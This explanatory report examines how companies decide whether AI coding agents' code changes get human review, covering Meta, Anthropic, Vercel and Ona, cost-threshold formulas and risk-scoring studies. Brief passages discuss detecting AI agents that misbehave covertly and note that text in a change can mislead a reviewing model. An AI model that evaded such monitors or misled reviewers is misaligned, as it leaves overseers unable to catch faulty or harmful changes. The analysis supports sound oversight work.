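# Who decides when an AI agent's code change needs human review

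## What is being decided when an AI agent's code change goes to a person or past one?

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the program. Software companies rely on it to catch mistakes, keep code readable and spread knowledge of how their systems work. AI agents, which write and submit code with little or no step-by-step human direction, now produce changes faster than people can read them closely. Some organisations have begun to let some of these changes go live after checks by software alone.

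Each decision is about a change, which is one proposed edit to a codebase (all of a program's source code). Most companies call a change a pull request, though Meta calls it a diff.

### The route from task to live system

Deleting code that a program no longer uses is a typical job for an agent. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent named RACER does it at Meta. A developer assigns the task, or a companion program finds the unused code on a quality dashboard and creates the task. RACER follows a runbook, a prepared set of instructions for one type of change. It writes the edit in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from the live product.

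The change then goes through automated tests, which are small programs that run parts of the software and compare the results with the expected ones. When a test fails, RACER tries again. Tests catch only what somebody thought to test for, so companies also scan for common problems. GitHub, the code-hosting service, says it scans new code from its Copilot coding agent for security flaws, outside components with known vulnerabilities, and passwords or access keys left in the text.

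The agent now submits the change. On GitHub, the change sits on a branch, a separate copy of the codebase that can be edited without affecting the main version. The pull request is a proposal to merge that branch into the main version. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, one page shows the description, the test results, the discussion and the changes to each file.

In human review, a person other than the author reads that display and approves the change, rejects it, or asks for alterations. RACER revises its work in response to comments. When Adams and colleagues wrote, RACER was landing about 3,000 changes a week, 59% of them without human revisions.

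Approving a change is separate from reading it, although a single click often records both. Approval formally permits a change to go into the codebase, and software can give it as easily as a person can. Auto-approval is approval by software with no human reviewer.

Merging a change (Meta calls this "landing" it) adds it to the shared codebase, but users may not see it for a while. Large services release new code in stages, often starting with a canary release, which gives the new version to a small share of machines or users and expands if nothing breaks. Engineers watch logs and other measurements from the running system. If the change causes trouble, they revert it (undo it in the codebase) and roll the live system back to the earlier version. A failure serious enough for the company to record formally is called an incident.

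Review is therefore one safeguard among several. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) describes a change's whole route as a series of gates at which evidence about the change accumulates. The gates after merging work best against harm that shows up quickly and can be undone by engineers. Reverting a change restores the old code, but it does not bring back deleted customer records or make a leaked password secret again.

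### Approving a finished change is different from approving an agent's actions

People also approve an agent's actions while it is still working. Agents run commands that open files, install components and delete things, and many tools ask the user for approval before running a command that might do damage. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of that coding agent approve 97% of such prompts. Since August 2026, new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have by default sent each action to an automated check instead.

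Anthropic supported the switch with an experiment on 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced one prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were working in an artificial environment, and the dangerous prompt arrived in a stream of harmless ones, so 13.6% is not an estimate of the share of bad changes that code review stops. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code puts to them, so how often people object seems to depend a good deal on what they are asked to approve.

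A bad command can wipe a database before there is a finished change to review, while a bad code change normally doesn't affect the live system until someone merges and releases it. A company can automate approval of an agent's commands and still have people review its code changes. One Adobe team, for example, runs Claude Code in automatic mode, and its engineers receive finished pull requests to review. This report covers only the decision about whether a person reviews the finished change.

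### Four decisions behind one approval

When a person reads every change, the approve button covers four decisions that few people have reason to separate:

1. Which changes need a person? This is setting the rule.
2. Does this particular change need one? This is applying the rule.
3. Is this change good enough to merge? This is judging the change.
4. Who has to explain and repair the damage if it goes wrong? This is answering for the result.

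When a person reads every change, the rule is simple and applying it takes no thought. The reviewer judges the change, and the recorded names of the author and reviewer give at least a rough idea of who is accountable for it. Once some changes skip human review, it has to be settled separately who sets the rule, who applies it, who judges the change and who is accountable, and these can be different people or pieces of software.

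Claude Ship, a set of agents that Anthropic released in test form in November 2026, shows the separation clearly. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) explains that a team writes an approval policy in a file stored with the code. An agent called Claude Approvals reads the policy, approves the routine changes it covers and sends others to a person. A different agent, Code Review, looks for faults in the code. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, with the right policy and GitHub's automatic merging switched on, a change can go from submission to merge without a person touching it. People still took part in that outcome earlier, when they wrote the policy.

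The policy owner is whoever has the authority to write and change such a policy. The rule can be written in words or as a number. At a session that Willison, a software developer and blogger, transcribed in July 2026, members of Anthropic's Claude Code team said that people still review critical changes to the product, while the team relies more and more on automated review for its "outer layers". To apply that worded rule, somebody has to know which layer a file belongs to. A numerical rule needs a risk score and a review threshold. The risk score is a number or label that software gives a change to rank how likely it is to cause harm. The review threshold is the level of risk above which a person must review the change. Organisations inside Meta choose their own thresholds, and the company's automated review system, RADAR, applies them.

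Distinguishing these decisions matters most after a failure. Suppose a faulty edit to a shop's sales-tax calculation reaches customers. If the policy didn't cover tax and the software applied it correctly, the policy needs a new rule. If the policy required human review of any change touching tax but the software misclassified the edit as harmless cleanup, the sorting needs to improve. Human review failed only if a person reviewed the change and missed the fault, so hiring more reviewers would not have helped in the first two cases.

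In practice, applying a rule about human review overlaps with judging the code. A team using Claude Approvals can make approval depend on what Code Review found, so a judgement about the code helps determine whether a person sees it. If Code Review misses a fault, the change may therefore go through without a person checking it.

When Anthropic introduced its reviewing agent earlier in 2026, it wrote in *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* that the agent would not approve pull requests: "that's still a human call". By November it was offering an agent that does approve them. ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's explanation that having a person approve every change is easy to keep up with "when people write every line". The team still sets the rule for which changes need human review, but it can now let the agent apply that rule and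 judge routine changes.

Answering for the result is the hardest of the four to hand to software, since an agent cannot lose its job or face a customer. GitHub ties each piece of its Copilot agent's work to a person. It records the agent as author and the developer who requested the work as co-author, and that developer may not approve the resulting pull request. If the agent runs on a schedule, GitHub attributes the work to whoever set up the schedule. Ownership is less clear in other workplaces. *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa*, in the Finnish trade publication ETN, reports figures from the analytics company LinearB on 2.7 million pull requests, in which agents' changes waited more than five times as long for review as other changes did. One reason the article gives is that an agent's change may have no clear owner to see it through. LinearB sells tools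 for this problem, but the explanation is plausible because nobody pushes for a review of a change that nobody regards as theirs.

### Why the old answer stopped working

People can review every code change as long as the amount of code grows no faster than their capacity to review it. Adams and colleagues report that at Meta, the amount of code in each change that people landed rose by 105.9% in a year, and the number of changes per developer per month rose by 51%. They attribute more than 80% of the increase in the number of changes to AI agents. If the two growth figures describe roughly the same body of work, each developer was sending about three times as much code to review as a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

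This is happening outside Meta too. The analytics company DX found in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* that its customers' median pull request grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026. Bhati cites research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, which estimates that the move to autonomous agents raised the number of recorded code edits by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Bhati takes this to mean that work piles up somewhere between writing and release, and review is an obvious place for that to happen.

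*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of how one company coped. The researchers, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, tracked 802 developers and 196,212 changes at a mid-sized business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study, about 90% of changes carried the company's label for AI authorship. The volume of changes had reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5 times.

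The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The fall to 68% understates the shift because the total number of changes was growing so fast. If 89% was still the rate in early 2025, people at the company reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, and the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

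The remaining reviews were also less likely to include written comments. The share of all changes with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved silently held steady at around half, so most of the lost coverage was reviews with comments. A silent approval isn't necessarily careless, since a competent reviewer may have nothing to add, but that explanation is less convincing when each reviewer's load has doubled. AI-labeled changes were about as likely to get a human review as other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, so people were not reviewing agents' work more lightly than their colleagues' work.

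The company kept up because more changes bypassed commented human review, which brought overall waiting times back down. Among changes that did receive such a review, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from start to finish before the surge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Late in the period, the company began routing some changes through AI review and auto-approval, so at least part of the fall in human review was deliberate.

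The share of changes that were reverts did not rise. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They are right to claim no more, since a count of reverts misses undiscovered defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI and had no cap on its spending on AI tools.

The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed and doesn't show a steady decline towards no review at all. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects and found no recorded review on 61% of them. A person took part in the recorded review of only about 16%, although maintainers sometimes read a change without leaving a record. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports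 that human review comments per thousand lines of code have fallen by roughly half since early 2024 in open-source AI research projects. In those projects, the share of AI-written changes with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower than that of other changes. This gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests that it comes from a minority of very prolific accounts. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that review coverage is still lower for agents' changes than for human ones but has been improving.

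He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may be merged on software's approval alone, and to keep track of which code people no longer read. Few companies seem to have done this. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. Of those surveyed, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on agents to review the code those agents wrote. Only 14% said their organisations had clear, consistently applied standards for reviewing AI-generated code.

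## When is a human review worth what it costs?

Before a company can decide which changes may skip human review, it has to ask what a review buys. It pays for the reviewer's time and for the wait, and in return it gets a chance of stopping a bad change before it does harm. Four quantities settle whether that is a good purchase:

- **p**, the error probability: the chance, given what the company knows about a change, that it will cause harm if it goes live.
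- **L**, the error cost: the loss if a bad change goes live.
- **R**, the review cost: the reviewer's time plus the cost of the delay.
- **d**, the catch rate: the share of bad changes that a human review stops.

R is fairly easy to estimate. The other three are much harder, but it helps to see first how a company would use them.

### The basic rule

Suppose the company merges a change without human review, and it loses L dollars with probability p and nothing otherwise. Its average loss is pL. For example, a 2% chance of losing $5,000 is an average loss of $100 per change.

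If a person reviews the change first, the company pays R every time. The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the bad changes, so the average cost is R + (1 − d)pL.

Review is the cheaper choice when R + (1 − d)pL is less than pL, which simplifies to R < dpL. The right-hand side is the average loss that the review avoids: the chance that the change is bad, times the chance that the reviewer catches it, times the damage it would have done. Dividing both sides by dL gives the review threshold:

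**Review when p > R/(dL).**

The table applies the rule to three changes, with a review cost of $60. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change | Loss if bad (L) | Threshold if reviewers catch half (d = 0.5) | Threshold if they catch one in twenty (d = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation fix | $200 | 60% | never worth reviewing |
| Ordinary feature | $5,000 | 2.4% | 24% |
| Payments change | $500,000 | 0.024% | 0.24% |

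If reviewers catch half of the bad changes, reviewing a documentation fix is worth the cost only when the fix is more likely to be bad than good. For a payments change, a risk of about 1 in 4,200 is enough. The thresholds differ only because L, the loss from a bad change, differs, so a company that sets one probability threshold for its whole codebase will review too many documentation fixes, too few payments changes, or both.

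When the catch rate falls to 0.05, every threshold rises tenfold. The documentation fix would need a 600% chance of being bad to justify a review, which is impossible. For a feature with a 10% risk, a good review avoids $250 of loss on average and a poor one avoids $25, but both cost $60. By this formula, a weak review is worth buying less often, even though people may feel that careless reviewing is a reason to require more of it. The change is still as dangerous as it was, so the company needs better reviewers or some other safeguard.

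In this rule, p is the risk that remains after the automated tests and scans have passed, and d counts only what a person catches beyond them. Measuring p earlier is an easy mistake, and it overstates the value of human review by including faults that software would have stopped anyway. L should likewise allow for the safeguards after merging. If a canary release would expose a fault while it affects 1% of users, the loss is much smaller than if everybody got the change at once.

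The rule also leaves out the benefits of review other than stopping faults, such as shared knowledge of the code. A company that values these at $20 a review can subtract that from R, which lowers the threshold for the feature from 2.4% to 1.6%.

### Sending the change back

Software can also return a doubtful change to the agent for another attempt. If we assume for now that the second attempt is sound, this costs the same amount, A, however risky the original change was.

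Review beats sending back when R + (1 − d)pL is less than A, or p < (A − R)/((1 − d)L). Together with the basic rule, this makes review the best option only inside a band:

**R/(dL) < p < (A − R)/((1 − d)L).**

Below the band the company should merge without review, and above it the agent should try again. The band exists only if R is less than dA. When pL equals A, merging a change costs the same as sending it back, and reviewing it costs R and avoids dA. The other two options are least attractive at that point, so if a review isn't worthwhile there, it isn't worthwhile for any change.

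For the same $5,000 feature, with R at $60 and d at 0.5, if another attempt costs $150, then dA is $75 and the band runs from 2.4% to 3.6%. At a 3% risk, merging and sending back each cost $150 on average, while review costs $135. If another attempt costs $100, dA is $50, which is less than R, and the band disappears. The company should then merge the feature without review when its risk is below 2% and send it back without review when the risk is higher.

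This result seems to count against human review, increasingly so as agents' labour gets cheaper, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the second attempt is sound. If that attempt still has a 1% chance of being bad, the expected loss adds $50 to its $100 cost, for a total of $150, and the band from 2.4% to 3.6% returns. An agent may well repeat the mistake if it isn't told what was wrong, and a reviewer's comment is one way to tell it.

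The calculation also omits some costs of review. If repairing a fault that a reviewer catches costs another $150, that adds $2.25 to the average cost of reviewing a feature with a 3% risk. Reviewers also reject some sound changes. If they reject one in ten, at $150 each, that adds about $14.50. Review then costs nearly $152 on average, against $150 for either alternative, so there is again no range of risk where review is the cheapest option. For ordinary features at these prices, whether human review is worth the cost is a close call, and small corrections can reverse the answer.

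Doctors face the same three-way choice when they decide whether to withhold treatment, order a test, or treat without testing. Withholding treatment corresponds to merging the change, testing to human review, and treating to sending the change back. In *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived two threshold probabilities of disease and advised testing only when a patient's probability falls between them. The medical version includes false alarms from the start. In *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, the formula for the value of a test has a separate term for healthy patients who are treated because of a wrong result.

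Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* warns against treating d as a constant. Many tests give a reading on a scale, and the best cut-off depends on how likely the disease was beforehand. Analysts who assume fixed accuracy therefore recommend too little testing. A code reviewer can adjust similarly, by rejecting a high-risk change on slight suspicion and a low-risk one only on clear evidence. If reviewers do this, the true band is wider than the one the formula gives.

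### The reject option and learning to defer

Engineers first worked out a rule of this kind for machines that read printed characters, such as the magnetic-ink numerals on cheques. C. K. Chow, at the Burroughs Corporation and later at IBM, published it in papers of 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). Chow's machine either identifies a character or rejects it, and rejected characters go to "exceptional handling, such as rescan or manual inspection".

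Chow assigned a cost to an error (W_e), to a rejection (W_r) and to a correct reading (W_c). The machine should reject a character when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds

t = (W_r − W_c)/(W_e − W_c).

If a correct reading costs nothing, a rejection costs R and an error costs L, then the threshold t is R/L. This is the review rule with d equal to 1, which assumes that manual inspection has a fixed cost and the inspector is always right. For the $5,000 feature, the threshold would be 1.2%, half the figure for a reviewer who catches half of the bad changes.

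If the cost of rejection is high enough, rejecting is never worthwhile. With two possible characters, the machine's best guess is wrong at most half the time, so it never rejects anything if t is above one half. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) makes the same point about fixed costs in general. The documentation fix with the careless reviewer is an example.

For two classes, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) expresses Chow's rule as a middle band of probabilities in which the machine rejects a case, meaning it declines to decide. If a rejection counts as 0.2 of an error, the machine decides alone when its probability is below 20% or above 80%, and rejects in between. The rule only requires knowing which side of each limit the probability falls on. Likewise, if the review threshold for a code change that adds a feature is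 2.4%, confusing a 5% risk with a 15% risk doesn't change the decision, but confusing 2% with 3% does.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. A company that knows its scoring software consistently underrates the risk of database changes could similarly lower the review threshold for those changes alone.

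Chow's 1970 paper also gives a way to check whether the machine's probabilities are right. If they are, the error rate among accepted cases follows from the share of cases the machine rejects at each threshold, without anybody having to find the errors. A company could use this to calculate how many unreviewed changes should go wrong, then compare that with how many did. A large gap would mean that the scores are not true probabilities.

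In research on "learning to defer", a system learns when to decide for itself and when to pass a case to an expert who also makes mistakes. According to *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), this generalises the older work on rejection, and Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is always right. Later work often adds a penalty for each deferral. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) does so for models that are already trained, and proves that its method is equivalent to Chow's rule under suitable settings.

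If reviewers can miss faults, a review can be worth more on a safer change than on a riskier one. Suppose a bad change causes a $5,000 loss. A sprawling feature has a 10% chance of being bad, but a reviewer would catch only one fault in twenty, so a review avoids $25 of loss on average. A short, readable feature has a 3% chance of being bad, and a reviewer would catch half the faults, so a review avoids $75. If each review costs $60, a person should review the short feature, and the agent should split the sprawling one into pieces that a reviewer can follow.

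An agent's confidence in its own work is a poor basis for deciding whether a human should review it, so the decision needs a separate estimate of the risk. *Removable Defects* (2026), which applies Chow's rule to AI systems that must either act or escalate, cites a 2016 proof by Cortes and colleagues. The proof shows that when the acting system is limited in what it can represent, a cut-off on its own confidence does not select the best set of cases to escalate.

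### Accepting or rejecting without a reviewer

A simpler formula appears in work on AI code reviewers, and it is easy to mistake for the review threshold. Suppose software must accept or reject a change on the evidence it already has. Let C_FA be the cost of accepting a bad change and C_FR the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting costs pC_FA on average and rejecting costs (1 − p)C_FR, so the software should reject when

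**p ≥ C_FR/(C_FA + C_FR).**

If a false acceptance and a false rejection are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. If a false acceptance is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

The formula leaves out R and d because it only covers whether to accept or reject a feature, not whether to pay for a review. Suppose a bad feature costs $5,000, rejecting a good one costs $500, and this feature has a 5% risk of being bad. The accept-or-reject rule accepts it, at an average cost of $250. Adding a $60 review that catches half of the bad changes lowers the average cost to $185. A company that used the rule's 9.1% threshold to decide when to review would accept this feature unread and pay $65 more on average.

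Both formulas keep the probability of failure separate from the costs, since a change doesn't become more likely to fail just because failure would be expensive. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested whether AI reviewers also keep the two separate. They gave four AI reviewers 720 patches (proposed code changes), half of which had failed their tests. The reviewers judged each patch on the same evidence under two sets of instructions. One set treated the two errors as equally bad, while the other treated false acceptance as ten times worse and stated the resulting threshold.

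The reported probabilities of failure moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. For three of the four systems, this was more than the variation between repeated runs of the same prompt could explain. One of them, Mistral's, often seems to have taken its answer from the instructions. When the accompanying evidence indicated no problem, it reported exactly the threshold value in 37 of the 80 cases where the prompt stated that value, and in none of the 80 where the prompt left it out.

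The reviewers' decisions were also worse under the high-cost instructions, with losses 1.4 to 3.7 times those from rejecting every patch. When the researchers took the probabilities given under equal costs and applied the 10:1 rule in ordinary code, losses fell to 1.0 to 1.13 times that baseline. So it is safer to ask the model only how likely the change is to fail, and to keep the costs in a separate program that makes the decision.

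That separation did not make the estimates good enough for high-stakes decisions. Kudum and colleagues built a pipeline that combined a reviewer's estimate with a second model's and applied the costs in code. It accepted 58% to 68% of patches when the costs were equal and none when the ratio was 10:1. Half of the patches were deliberately chosen to be bad, so a company whose agents usually write sound code could expect to accept some even at 10:1. Still, when errors are costly and the risk score is weak, software may be unable to approve any patch safely.

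### When reviewers run out of time

The threshold R/(dL) assumes that the company can always buy one more review at price R. In any week the number of reviewers is fixed, and more changes may pass the threshold than they can read. The company then has to rank the changes by the expected loss avoided per minute of review, which is dpL divided by the minutes the review takes. Reviewers start at the top of the list and stop when their time runs out.

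Suppose a payments change has a 0.1% risk of causing a $500,000 loss, and a review has a 50% chance of catching the problem. The review takes an hour and avoids $250 in losses on average, or about $4 a minute. A feature with a 3% risk of causing a $5,000 loss takes ten minutes to review. At the same catch rate, that review avoids $75, or $7.50 a minute. Reviewing six such features takes an hour and avoids $450. If only one hour is left, it should go to the features, even though reviewing any one of them avoids less loss than reviewing the payments change.

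The value of reviewers' time depends on how much loss the last review that fits into the week avoids. If that review avoids $5 of loss a minute, adding another ten-minute review means giving up $50 of protection elsewhere, whatever the reviewer's salary. R should go up accordingly, and so should the threshold. A company whose number of code changes grows much faster than its number of reviewers, like the one He and colleagues studied, can't sensibly keep its old thresholds.

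Chow's 1957 paper considers a simple version of this problem, in which a fixed share of cases is rejected and the aim is to make the fewest errors. The best rule is again to reject the cases most likely to be wrong, with the cut-off set to reject that share. The 1970 paper adds that the first rejections reduce errors the most, and that each further reduction takes more rejections. A company that already reviews the riskiest tenth of its code changes should therefore expect less benefit from reviewing the next tenth.

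Some evidence suggests that concentrating human attention works better than spreading it. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, reports an experiment by Kale and colleagues on catching AI agents that misbehave covertly. Sending people only the cases that a monitoring system had flagged raised detection by about 15% compared with blanket oversight, at the same rate of false alarms. Covert misbehaviour in a test environment differs from ordinary bugs in a company's code, so the size of the gain may not carry over. Concentrating attention probably still helps, since a reviewer with twice as many changes to read has half as long for each.

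Jarmak also warns that a flagging system can produce more cases than reviewers can handle. A false-alarm rate of 1% across a million harmless actions produces 10,000 cases to review. If bad changes are rare, most of the queue will be false alarms, so a company has to consider the length of the queue when it chooses its threshold for flagging.

### Rare, very large losses

In the example with one hour left, nobody read the payments change. Many engineers would refuse to accept that, and not only because of the numbers in the example.

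A change to a company's backup system might have one chance in a million of destroying records that the company can't replace, at a cost of $50 million. The average loss is then $50 a change, and a reviewer who catches half of the bad changes avoids $25 of it. If a review costs $60, the change should be merged without one under the basic rule. If agents make 10,000 such changes a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% a year. Reviewing them all would halve that chance, which is worth about $250,000 a year on average, but it would cost $600,000, so the changes should still be merged without review under the rule.

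An advocate of fixed rules would have a person review every such change regardless of its score. One reason is that the average loss is a good guide when a company can absorb such losses many times over. A firm that a $50 million loss would bankrupt can't make up for it in good years, so it may reasonably pay more than the average loss to avoid the risk, as households do when they insure against fire. Failures may also come in clusters, because 10,000 changes by the same agent can share the same blind spot.

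The other main reason is that nobody knows p to within one in a million. The threshold in this example is 2.4 in a million. To be 95% confident that the true risk is lower, the company would need about 1.25 million comparable changes in a row without a disaster, which would take 125 years. If the risk is one in 100,000, each review avoids an average loss of $250, so skipping reviews was a bad mistake. *Removable Defects* finds a similar difficulty for any detector that has to learn from data, because the number of labelled examples of fatal errors it needs grows in proportion to the loss. The paper argues that the company pays this training cost once and spreads it over every later use. That helps only if somebody can find or construct enough examples.

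Jarmak favors fixed rules. Agents would earn more freedom, one type of action at a time, by building up a good record, but irreversible actions and those that could do very widespread damage would always need a person's approval. The only support for this is one practitioner's article, which proposes the arrangement without measuring how it performs.

Defenders of the numerical rule can reply that a fixed rule also puts an implicit value on the loss. Reviewing every backup change makes sense if the company treats the $50 million loss as at least 2.4 times as bad as its dollar value, since that raises the benefit of a review from $25 to $60. Many companies would accept that multiplier for a loss they could not survive. They can be cautious and still use the formula by including the multiplier and a deliberately pessimistic p. *Removable Defects* calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not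 an engineering constant" and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can change the threshold as the stakes change.

Fixed rules are also crude. A rule that everything in the payments folder must be reviewed requires review of a corrected typo in a comment, but not of an edit to a shared date function that the payments code relies on. Reviewing the typo also leaves less time to review other changes.

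The objection about averages is the weaker of the two, because a company can answer it by giving large losses extra weight. Ignorance of p is harder to address, because even a pessimistic estimate is a guess. A fixed rule therefore makes most sense for a short list of changes whose worst outcome the company could neither survive nor undo, and for which it has no data to show whether p is above or below the threshold. Even then, the rule helps only as much as the reviewers catch faults. Requiring approval from someone who catches one fault in twenty would lower the yearly risk to the backups from 1% to 0.95%, and the $600,000 would probably do more good if spent on a second copy of the records in a place the agents can't reach.

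## How well can the probability of a bad change be estimated?

To use the review threshold, a company must estimate p, the error probability, before a change runs in the live system. Researchers have worked on such estimates for more than 25 years and can now rank changes from safest to riskiest fairly well. But the cost formula requires the share of changes at each rank that go wrong, which must be estimated separately.

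### Defect prediction before AI agents

Early researchers tried to predict which parts of a program would contain faults. *Predicting fault incidence using software change history* (2000) examined a very large, long-lived system and found that the history of a piece of code, such as how often people had changed it, generally predicted faults better than measurements of the code itself.

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) scored each change when the developer submitted it, using 14 measurements that included the change's size, the number of files it touched and the author's experience. Scoring changes rather than whole files means that nobody has to work out which edit caused the problem, perhaps long after its author has forgotten the details. Across 11 projects and more than 250,000 changes, their models identified 64%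 of the changes that introduced defects. A team that followed the ranking could have found 35% of the bad changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change.

Useful predictions don't necessarily change what people do. *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) found no identifiable change in developers' behaviour after a prediction algorithm was deployed across Google. At companies that skip human review for low-risk changes, however, the risk score helps decide whether anybody looks at a change, so it has an effect even if every engineer ignores it, and its errors matter more.

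### Learning from past incidents

Meta's Diff Risk Score relies on the company's incident records. After a serious failure, experts identify the change that triggered it, so Meta can label every past change by whether it caused an incident. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) reports a training set of 855,282 labelled changes from one part of the company, of which 1,981 had caused incidents.

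They started with a logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted measurements and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. Engineers chose about a dozen measurements from nearly 100, such as the number of files in the change, whether one of those files had caused an incident before, and how many changes the author had landed. The formula doesn't use the content of the code, so it might flag a change that only adds comments because the file had caused an incident before.

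Abreu and colleagues estimated risk with a language model that Meta had already trained on its own past code changes. They showed it each change's title, test plan and edited lines, followed by the correct label, and trained it to predict that label. The risk score for a new change is the probability that the model assigns to "1", the label for a bad change, as the next piece of text. They decided against asking a model to write down a number because it might use the scale differently from one change to the next. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, 2026) describes the same method still in use, with a warning on changes above the 95th percentile of risk.

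Abreu and colleagues tested the model on 181,052 later changes, 305 of which caused incidents. The 10% of changes it ranked riskiest included 42.3% of those that caused incidents, compared with 27.9% for the logistic regression and an expected 10% for a random choice. The riskiest half included 88.5%. The model did almost as well in a second part of Meta whose changes it had not trained on.

Meta (2025) counted 19 uses for the score and described its understanding of risk as imperfect and statistical. An engineer also can't tell from a high score where to look. In *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes*, Liu, Jabre and colleagues (2026) tried highlighting the two blocks of code that the model had given the most weight. In 54% of cases, these blocks covered the lines that experts blamed for an outage.

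### Asking a language model to label the change

Few companies have thousands of recorded incidents to train on. Vercel, a web-hosting company, instead gives Google's Gemini model the edited lines, title and description of each change and asks it to label the risk HIGH or LOW. As Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* explains, the model must quote evidence from the code, then give its reasoning, then choose the label. If it finds no evidence of risk, it chooses LOW. Whatever the model's label, a change to 100 or more files counts as HIGH, and a change to certain protected files always goes to a person.

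HIGH covers authentication (checking who a user is), payments, data integrity, security and infrastructure, while LOW covers things like styling and documentation. Vercel adjusted the instructions to prefer a false HIGH, which wastes a review, over a false LOW, which lets a risky change through. The classifier labels 92% of security changes and 0.2% of styling changes HIGH. Each assessment costs about five cents.

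Meta's RADAR system adds a reviewing model to the Diff Risk Score. Adams and colleagues explain that this model compares every part of a change with lists of safe and risky signals. Deleting unused code and adding tests are safe signals, while logic errors, security flaws and substantial restructuring are risky ones. The model can approve a change only if every part fits a safe category, there are no risky signals, and it reports confidence of at least 8 out of 10. Text inside a change can mislead a model that reads it.

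In *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's streaming service compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a model trained on 28 measurements of each code change. Of the 2,980 changes used, 149 (5%) had caused incidents. Claude, given a few labelled examples, flagged 78% of these bad changes, but only 16% of its flags were correct. The trained model flagged 79% of them, and 93% of its flags were correct.

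The two models differ mostly in how many reviews they would waste on sound changes. By those percentages, the language model flagged about 740 changes, including about 620 sound ones, and the trained model flagged about 130, including about 10 sound ones. About 1.5% of the changes the language model left unflagged had caused incidents, compared with about 1.1% for the trained model. Both rates are below the 2.4% threshold for the $5,000 feature in the previous section, so a company using that threshold could merge the changes either model left unflagged without review.

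The trained model's result may overstate how well it would perform in practice. Kurup and colleagues repeatedly trained it on nine tenths of the changes and tested it on the rest, while Abreu and colleagues tested on changes made after the training period, which is closer to real use. The language models in the comparison date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Fixed criteria

Ona, a company that sells AI coding tools, uses a checklist. According to Stark (2026), in *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%*, a change counts as low-risk only if it meets all six criteria:

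- It adds and deletes fewer than 1,000 lines in total.
- It leaves protobuf files alone (these define the format of data that programs exchange).
- It includes no database migration, meaning an alteration to how a database is organised.
- It doesn't touch infrastructure or the settings for automated building and testing.
- It doesn't touch the logic that decides who can log in and what they may do.
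- It doesn't touch audit logs or monitoring.

An AI agent checks each change against the six criteria and posts its reasoning on each. It also reviews the code and can send a change to a person even if the change meets all six. Engineers may not classify their own changes, because they would be tempted to call a risky one safe.

A checklist is easier to inspect than a trained model, but it still requires judgement. A script can count lines, while deciding whether an edit affects login logic sometimes requires understanding the code. The line limit may also be a weak guide to risk. When Kurup and colleagues trained their model only on measures of how much code had changed, it found 61% of the bad changes, and 54% of its flags were correct. When they used only measures of the code's structure, such as the number and nesting of its branches, it found 78%, and 85% of its flags were correct.

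Ona wrote its policy after spending two weeks noting which changes human reviewers approved without adding anything. These notes show where reviewers contributed nothing, but they are weaker evidence that the changes were safe, since a reviewer can approve a faulty change without comment. Ona was therefore learning more about d, the catch rate in the cost formula, than about p.

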